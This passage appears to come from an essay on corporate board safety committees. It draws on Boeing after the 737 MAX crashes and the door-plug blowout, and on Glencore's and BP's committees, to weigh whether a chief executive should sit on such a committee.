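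Strine also had to decide whether one of Blue Bell's directors, W.J. Rankin, could impartially consider suing the chief executive, Paul Kruse. A lower court had thought he could, because he had voted against Kruse on whether to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. But Rankin owed his career to Kruse's family, which had also led a campaign to name a college building after him. Strine found reason to doubt Rankin's impartiality, because suing someone is much harder than disagreeing with him about governance. A director who votes to separate the two jobs may therefore still be too close to the chief executive to investigate him.

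Boeing's directors made similar arguments to Blue Bell's. They pointed to a factory visit, slides that listed safety as an "enduring value", and their monitoring of the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX. Zurn was not persuaded and let the main claim go ahead. The board then agreed to a settlement of $237.5 million, as JD Supra reported. The shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, so the claim was for the company's losses, not those of the victims' families. The settlement was about 1 per cent of the $22.5 billion that the crisis had already cost Boeing, by the company's own 2020 estimate.

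The law requires directors to try to oversee safety, but it doesn't require them to succeed. Strine cited an earlier case in which a court dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors, although the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths. General Motors had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the shareholders argued only that it should have been better. Directors therefore have a strong legal reason to set up a safety committee and hold regular meetings, but a much weaker one to make sure the committee works well.

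### The changes of 2019

In April 2019 Boeing's board set up a temporary committee to examine how the company designed and built aircraft. The committee's chair, the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, was the only director at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions. The board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August on the temporary committee's recommendation.

Boeing (2019) announced three members. Giambastiani, who had spent his career in nuclear submarines, was again chair. The others were Lynn Good, chief executive of the power company Duke Energy, and Lawrence Kellner, a former chief executive of Continental Airlines. None of them worked for Boeing, and all had experience in industries where mistakes can kill people. But the shareholders named all three as defendants in their suit. They were independent of Muilenburg in the usual formal sense, but any serious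 review of the board's earlier oversight would have required them to examine their own conduct.

The committee's remit covered design, manufacture and maintenance. In a list of its reforms, Boeing said the committee "oversees and ensures" safety, but under its charter the committee's purpose is only to assist the board with oversight.

The new reporting lines probably mattered more than the membership. The board recommended a new safety organisation that would investigate employees' anonymous concerns and complaints of undue pressure, and report directly to the committee as well as to senior management. It would also oversee the safety review boards, whose information had never reached the directors. Boeing's engineers would report to the chief engineer, who would see every safety report and answer to Muilenburg. The committee therefore gained a second source of information, although the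 people who supplied it still worked for the chief executive.

The changes also meant that by late 2019 Muilenburg was, for the first time, getting detailed weekly reports on possible safety problems that engineers had discussed. He eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the 737 MAX soon after the first crash. His lack of information is a partial defence, because he could not have passed on what he didn't know. But early in 2019 he knew about text messages in which a Boeing pilot wrote that he had unknowingly "lied to the regulators". Boeing did not give the messages to the FAA until October.

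Muilenburg was still chair when Boeing announced the committee in September. The board gave the chair to Calhoun the next month but still publicly supported Muilenburg. In early November, Calhoun said that from the board's point of view "Dennis has done everything right". The board voted to dismiss Muilenburg in December, and Calhoun became chief executive in January 2020. Calhoun had led the outside directors during both crashes, and had told newspapers that the board met "very, very quickly" after the first one, a statement that Zurn called false.

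### Four missing bolts

By December 2021, Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) limited membership to independent directors, which excluded the chief executive. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2023) cited the committee and "formal lines of communication" as part of the company's work to improve safety oversight.

On 18 September 2023, workers at the Renton factory opened a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, so that others could repair rivets. They did not create the record Boeing required. Someone closed the plug the next day without refitting its four bolts. None of the technicians trained for the job was at work at the time, and because there was no record, nobody inspected the plug. On 5 January 2024 it came off an Alaska Airlines plane at nearly 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Michigan Public (2025) reported that any one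 of the bolts could have prevented the accident, and that investigators still did not know who had closed the plug.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) also reports that the company's safety management system, its programme for finding and reducing hazards, was inadequate in the two years before the accident and did not identify risks proactively. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not made Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" failures to follow the rules for removing parts. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said the problems "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

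By then, Boeing's committee had existed for more than four years, without the chief executive as a member and with manufacturing in its remit. Keeping him off was clearly not enough to make the factory follow its own rules. The NTSB's announcement does not discuss the committee, so it does not show whether the directors knew about the record-keeping problem and did too little, or never heard of it.

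### What a committee could have caught

A board committee could have noticed that the factory often failed to record the removal of parts, though it could not have been expected to notice one missing record on one aircraft. Suppose workers remove a part in 1,000 repairs a year and fail to record the removal in ten of them. An auditor picks 100 of these repairs at random and compares the work with the paperwork. The auditor has only a 10 per cent chance of checking any particular unrecorded removal, but about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. The committee can then ask for an explanation and a larger sample if the auditor finds one.

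The committee would have to know what to ask for. Executives can accurately describe a safety programme to a committee even when people in the factory barely understand it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, after the accident, members of the NTSB wanted Boeing to make sure everyone in the company understood its safety plan as well as executives did. Directors who heard only from the people who designed the plan could easily have missed that gap in understanding.

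The first 737 MAX crash offered a much better opportunity. The FAA quickly estimated that if Boeing did not correct MCAS, the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years on average. Boeing's own assessment was consistent with this, but management did not brief the board on the risk. The two crashes were 132 days apart. If crashes happened at random at the rate the FAA estimated, the chance of at least one more in that time was:

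with one crash every three years: 1 − e^(−132 ÷ 1,095) ≈ 11%

with one crash every two years: 1 − e^(−132 ÷ 730) ≈ 17%

These figures do not include any benefit from the instructions that Boeing and the FAA sent to pilots in November. Even so, a committee that received the estimate would have had a strong reason to consider grounding the aircraft. The committee might still have decided against grounding. The FAA had the same estimate and let the 737 MAX keep flying until three days after the second crash.

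The committee would have been less likely to discover the danger of MCAS before the first crash than after it. Boeing had concluded that MCAS was not a "safety-critical system" and assumed in its analysis that pilots would respond to a failure within four seconds. If the committee had asked for a list of the most dangerous systems, MCAS might not have been on it. The committee would have needed to hear from the engineer who asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, or to have its own expert check the four-second assumption.

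No one can tell from Boeing's history how much difference it made to keep the chief executive off the committee. The company never had a board safety committee with Muilenburg on it for comparison, and it changed its chair, its chief executive and its reporting lines within a few months of creating the committee. The door-plug accident doesn't prove that the committee was useless, because it may have prevented other accidents that no one would know about.

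### The board in 2025 and 2026

Boeing has kept the jobs of chair and chief executive separate. In May 2026, its *Corporate Governance* page listed Steve Mollenkopf, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, as independent chair, and Kelly Ortberg as chief executive and a director. The board also included John Richardson, a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and Bradley Tilden, a former chief executive of Alaska Airlines. If Boeing's safety record improves, the board may deserve only part of the credit, because the FAA says it has "fundamentally changed" its oversight of the company since the accident.

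Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025), which the board amended that December, still allows only independent directors as members. They advise on the safety part of Ortberg's performance review, and they can invite him to meetings and hire outside experts at Boeing's expense. The chief engineer and the chief aerospace safety officer must make sure every meeting covers significant safety events since the last one.

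Boeing's committee has less power than OpenAI's, which can halt a release. It makes recommendations to the full board, where Ortberg has a vote, and the board can remove the committee's members at any time. A power to stop deliveries could have helped in November 2018, although the full board could already order management to act. Nobody had reported the missing bolt, so the power would not have helped in that case.

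The charter is stronger on getting information to the directors. The committee must offer private sessions to the heads of safety, engineering, quality and manufacturing, among others, and twice a year it must review how the company handles concerns that employees submit through an internal reporting system. In a private session in 2023, a manufacturing executive could have told the directors about the missing records, but only if that executive knew how often workers skipped them and thought the directors needed to know.

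## Mining companies: the case for a chief executive on the committee

Boeing kept its chief executive off its safety committee, but that did not ensure the directors heard about problems in the factory. One response would be to put him back on, because he usually knows more about the company than any outside director. Mining is a good industry for examining this idea. Glencore, for example, has had a board safety committee for many years and publishes the number of people who die at its sites.

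### Glencore's committee without Gary Nagle

Glencore, which produces and trades copper, coal and dozens of other commodities, has had a board committee on health, safety, environment and communities since it listed its shares in 2011. The board could once have appointed the chief executive to this committee for one term of up to three years. The committee's *Terms of Reference* (2018) required at least two members and did not expressly bar executives, but only independent members could stay after their first term, for up to six more years.

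Glencore's *Annual Report 2022* names four members of the committee, and Gary Nagle, who became chief executive in July 2021, is not among them. He was not a member in 2025 either. According to Glencore's *Corporate Governance and Board Committees reports 2025*, the members then were John Wallington (chair), Cynthia Carroll, and Kalidas Madhavpeddi, who also chairs the board. The committee met four times that year and reviewed investigations into deaths, safety audit results, and plans for improving safety where performance was poor. It also oversaw work on the company's tailings facilities, which store the waste left from processing ore.

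Glencore explains this division of work in its *Risk management section 2025* by saying that board committees oversee risks while the chief executive is accountable for daily operations. Nagle instead sits on a management committee on environmental, social and governance matters, which reports to the board.

Other companies have similar arrangements. Atalaya Mining's *Terms of Reference for the Sustainability Committee* (2026) give only members the right to attend meetings, and list the chief executive among the others who may attend. In March 2026, the oil company BP chose a non-executive director, Satish Pai, to chair its safety and sustainability committee, according to its *Directorate Change* (2026).

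Nagle loses very little by not being a member. Under the 2018 terms, any director could usually attend a meeting on request. All directors received the agenda, and normally the papers and minutes. The committee could only make recommendations to the board, where Nagle has a vote. In 2025 most directors attended meetings of committees they did not belong to, and the chief financial officer usually attended safety committee meetings.

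Nagle doesn't need a seat on the committee to tell it something. Even though he isn't a member, safety staff may still have to speak with him in the room.

Neither Glencore nor Atalaya is an example of a chief executive improving a safety committee by joining it, so the case for giving chief executives a seat has to rest on research into other kinds of committee and on an economic model of when chief executives tell directors the truth.

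### Why the number of deaths cannot settle the question

Four people died at Glencore's industrial sites in 2023, four in 2024 and two in 2025. The four deaths in 2024 came in what Quartr's *Glencore (GLEN) AGM 2025 summary* describes as the company's best year in a decade for injury rates. Madhavpeddi told shareholders in 2026 that Glencore had reduced fatalities, but that three colleagues in Kazakhstan had died "just a month ago", according to Barchart's *Glencore AGM Spotlights Copper Growth, Buybacks as Safety and Labor Concerns Loom*.

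The fall from four deaths to two may reflect better safety, or only luck. If a company's mines are dangerous enough to cause four deaths a year on average, and the deaths happen independently, the chance of two or fewer in any given year is:

e^(−4) × (1 + 4 + 4² ÷ 2) ≈ 24%

Nearly one year in four would look at least that good without any improvement.

Comparing companies is no easier. If one committee design halved the number of deaths from four a year to two, a researcher comparing two otherwise identical companies would need about 11 years of figures from each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would take longer in practice, because one accident can kill several people, as apparently happened in Kazakhstan. Real companies also differ in ways that affect deaths. One may have deep underground mines while another has open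 pits, and either may buy or sell a dangerous business during the study.

Deaths in ordinary years are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A tailings dam can stand for decades under a careless committee and then collapse. Glencore's committee focuses particularly on the dams whose failure would have the worst consequences, but good work on those dams would not change the yearly count of deaths.

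### What insiders bring to a committee

The best evidence for insiders comes from finance and investment committees. Klein (1998), in *Firm Performance and Board Committee Structure*, found little relation between a company's performance and the make-up of its whole board. But companies with a higher percentage of inside directors on these committees performed better by both accounting and stock market measures. Companies that significantly increased that percentage also had higher share returns and returns on investment in the same period than companies that reduced it.

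Klein's explanation is that insiders give the board valuable information about long-term investments, as Fama and Jensen had argued. In her later research on audit committees, she found evidence in favour of independent members. Both results can hold if a company needs different people to choose its investments and to check its accounts.

A safety committee considers safety spending and reviews investigations of deaths. Suppose a mine's engineers want to spend $20 million on new ventilation. Whether the money would save more lives there than at another site may depend on how long the mine will stay open, and the chief executive may be the only person at the meeting who knows that he is thinking of closing it in two years. If he rejects the request and a worker dies from bad air, the same committee has to review the investigation. His knowledge of the possible closure is still useful then,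 but the committee also has to consider whether he should have approved the ventilation.

Klein's finding is also limited because it covers inside directors in general, not chief executives specifically, and is a correlation. The good performance may have come first, with successful companies rewarding their executives with seats on important committees. But more recently, *The Upside of Finance Committees and Why Firms Create Them* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reported that companies with fully independent finance committees invested more efficiently and did better from mergers. So even for finance committees, the evidence for including insiders is mixed.

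Outside directors can know a lot about an industry, but that is different from knowing the company. Wallington has worked in mining for more than 40 years and once ran Anglo American's worldwide coal business. When Wallington was appointed, Madhavpeddi said in Glencore's *Board Changes* (2024) that the board needed several non-executive directors who could "challenge decision making from a technical as well as a commercial perspective". Wallington can probably recognise a bad ventilation plan without Nagle's help, but he cannot know about an unannounced closure unless someone tells him.

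Peter Coates, who chaired the committee from 2011 until he retired in 2024, had some of both. He had started running Glencore's coal mining business in 1994, when it was very small. A former executive like him knows how the company works and no longer has to please the chief executive to keep his job. But he may be reluctant to criticise practices he introduced or people he hired.

### When a stricter committee learns less

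A chief executive may not want to share what he knows. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a mathematical model of a board that both advises and monitors him. Sharing his information helps the directors advise him, but it also helps them monitor him, and they may interfere with a decision he wants to make. An independent board monitors more closely, so he risks more by sharing information with it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be best for the company.

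The invented software company illustrates this, with made-up figures and a much simpler calculation than the paper's. The chief executive knows that the product deleted customers' records in three trials, and he has to decide whether to tell the committee before the release.

1. If he tells the directors, their advice helps him to handle the problem, for instance by warning the right customers. He values this at $4 million.
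2. Once they know, they may delay the release. A delay would cost him $10 million in lost bonus and reputation. A lenient committee would order one 20 per cent of the time, and a strict committee 60 per cent.
3. If he keeps quiet, the directors think the product is safe and approve it. He gets no advice and no delay.

| Committee | Value of advice | Expected cost of delay | Net result of telling | Does he tell? | Chance of delay |
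|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | $4 million | 20% × $10 million = $2 million | +$2 million | Yes | 20% |
| Strict | $4 million | 60% × $10 million = $6 million | −$2 million | No | 0% |

The strict committee would stop three times as many of these releases if it knew about the failures, but it doesn't know, so it stops none. With these figures, the chief executive tells the truth only if the chance of a delay is below 40 per cent.

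This is the best argument for giving him a seat, but the committee would gain his honesty by giving up some of its power to stop him. He already has the information, and a seat makes him more willing to share it only because his vote and his presence make a delay less likely.

The argument also depends heavily on the third step, in which the directors learn nothing unless the chief executive tells them. Suppose instead that they have a 50 per cent chance of hearing about the failures from the testers. Keeping quiet now has an expected cost to him of 50% × 60% × $10 million, or $3 million, because the strict committee may find out and delay the release anyway. Telling them costs him only $2 million, after counting the value of their advice, so he does better to tell them, and the strict committee stops 60 per cent of these releases.

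The chief executive tells the committee, and strictness works as intended, only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. Otherwise he keeps quiet, and the strict committee stops fewer releases than the lenient one. Punishing concealment would lower that threshold. It would fall to one in six if the directors also cut his pay by $6 million when they caught him.

A committee can also refuse to assume that all is well when it hears nothing. If the directors must see the full test results before the product can be released, the chief executive gains nothing by withholding them. He could still leave out something the directors did not know to ask for, such as an informal warning from an engineer. But a committee whose approval is required is in a much better position than one that has to find a reason to intervene.

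### When outside directors cannot find out enough

The difficulty of getting information about a company also matters in practice. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied companies that new regulations had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved after the change if information about the company was easy to get, but got worse if it was hard to get. Because the companies had not chosen the change, this is stronger evidence than a simple correlation.

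This is a reason not to assume that more independence is always better. Outsiders would probably find an AI company hard to oversee, since few directors can tell whether a test for dangerous abilities was any good. A committee of outsiders who cannot judge the tests may approve a dangerous model, or delay a safe one for months over a trivial fault.

But Duchin and colleagues measured companies' performance, not their safety, and their result does not show that a chief executive should join the committee. When information is hard for directors to get, a company could instead appoint directors who already know the field, as Glencore did with Wallington and OpenAI did with Kolter, or let the committee hire people to interpret the tests.

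Outside directors also have limited time. Faleye and colleagues found that heavy committee work improved monitoring but weakened strategic advice, and that companies with small boards or complex operations lost more value. Glencore has only eight directors and operates in more than 35 countries. In 2025 Carroll served on its safety, ethics, nomination and pay committees. A larger board would help more than giving Nagle a seat, which would not make her less busy because the other members would still have to check what he told them.

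### A seat as a way of holding him responsible

Another argument for membership is that it ties the chief executive publicly to the results. If his name were on the committee's annual report, he could not easily treat safety as a matter for specialists. Managers might also take the committee more seriously if he belonged to it. The study of American workplaces found fewer injuries where the chief executive also chaired the board, which gives this argument some support. However, chairing a board confers far more power than a seat on a committee.

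Glencore has tried to hold Nagle responsible through his pay instead. In 2023 safety counted for 15 per cent of his annual bonus. After the four deaths that year, the pay committee cut the bonus by a further 5 per cent, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to Glencore's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). The further cut cost Nagle about $200,000, which was small next to the $5.8 million he still received in total, and by the third year it must have been fairly predictable.

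In 2024 shareholders approved a new policy that replaced the bonus with long-term share awards. Safety no longer has a fixed weight, although the pay committee can reduce an award to nothing after a very serious accident. In early 2026 the committee awarded Nagle shares worth $10.25 million, 97.6 per cent of the maximum, and cited one of the strongest safety performances of the past decade among his achievements. The deaths in Kazakhstan came a few weeks later. The shares take three years to vest, so the pay committee can still take later events into account.

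BP links its two committees more directly. Its *Annual Report and Form 20-F 2025* describes, in the section on directors' pay, a framework on workplace deaths that the company introduced in 2024 after consulting shareholders and the safety committee. The committee's involvement gives the directors who know most about an accident some influence over how it affects executives' pay.

A seat on the committee might make responsibility less clear. If Nagle and the outside directors approved a safety plan together and it failed, they would share the blame, and the directors would find it harder to criticise him for a decision they had also made. He is already accountable for operations without being on the committee. A personal certificate like the one Zuckerberg has to sign for the FTC would make a chief executive answerable for specific claims about safety without giving him a vote on whether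 to accept them.

### Ways to get the information without giving him a vote

The simplest alternative is to let the chief executive attend without a vote. He can explain the closure plan in the ventilation example, answer questions and hear the directors' concerns. But if Adams and Ferreira are right, he will share less with a strict committee even if he attends, so the committee also needs some way to learn what he leaves out.

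It can do this partly by meeting people without executives present. Glencore's audit committee has a private session with the outside auditor and the head of internal audit at every scheduled meeting. The company's account of the safety committee's work in 2025 does not mention any such sessions. But when directors visit a mine, they normally talk to a group of workers without managers in the room, and meet the local head of safety privately.

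These visits are useful because a miner may know that a safety rule isn't followed in practice. But the company plans them with local managers, who have time to prepare, and directors can see only a few sites each year. In 2025 they visited operations in Canada and South Africa, but the people who died the following spring worked in Kazakhstan.

Safety staff can warn the directors all year round if the chief executive does not control their careers. Glencore has partly limited that control. In 2022 it merged its safety auditors with its internal auditors under one head, who reported directly to the chair of the audit committee and only administratively to the chief executive, according to Glencore's *Publication of 2022 Annual and Climate Reports*.

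In 2025 none of the audit committee's members, Liz Hewitt, Martin Gilbert and Gill Marcus, served on the safety committee. The directors who regularly met the safety auditors' boss in private were therefore not the ones responsible for overseeing safety. The safety committee reviews the auditors' work, and its chair could presumably ask for a private meeting. Under the 2018 terms, the committee could question any employee, and the company had to tell employees to cooperate. A regular private session would be better, because asking for a meeting reveals that the director suspects something.

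Finally, the committee can hire its own experts. The 2018 terms allowed Glencore's safety committee to get outside professional advice at the company's expense. The pay committee spent $76,165 on advice from the consultancy Mercer in 2025. Glencore names no comparable adviser in its account of the safety committee's year, though the committee may have had one. A similar sum would probably pay an engineer to spend several weeks examining one dangerous mine, or an AI researcher to check whether a company's tests could miss a serious fault.

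Outside experts may spend a month studying a mine's ventilation system without learning that the chief executive plans to close the mine, so the committee still needs to hear from him. It can invite him to explain his plans at the start of the meeting, then ask him to leave before it questions the engineers and votes. OpenAI could likewise have called the five employees on its first committee as witnesses instead of making them members.

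This arrangement works less well when the committee mainly gives advice. If a mining company's committee only discusses how to divide next year's safety budget between sites, giving the chief executive a seat does little harm, and he may speak more openly to colleagues than to people questioning him. He could leave the room whenever the committee reviewed a death or one of his own decisions. But if the committee can stop a mine from operating or a product from going on sale, a vote gives him power over the people who are supposed to check him, and the directors can learn most of what he knows without giving him one.
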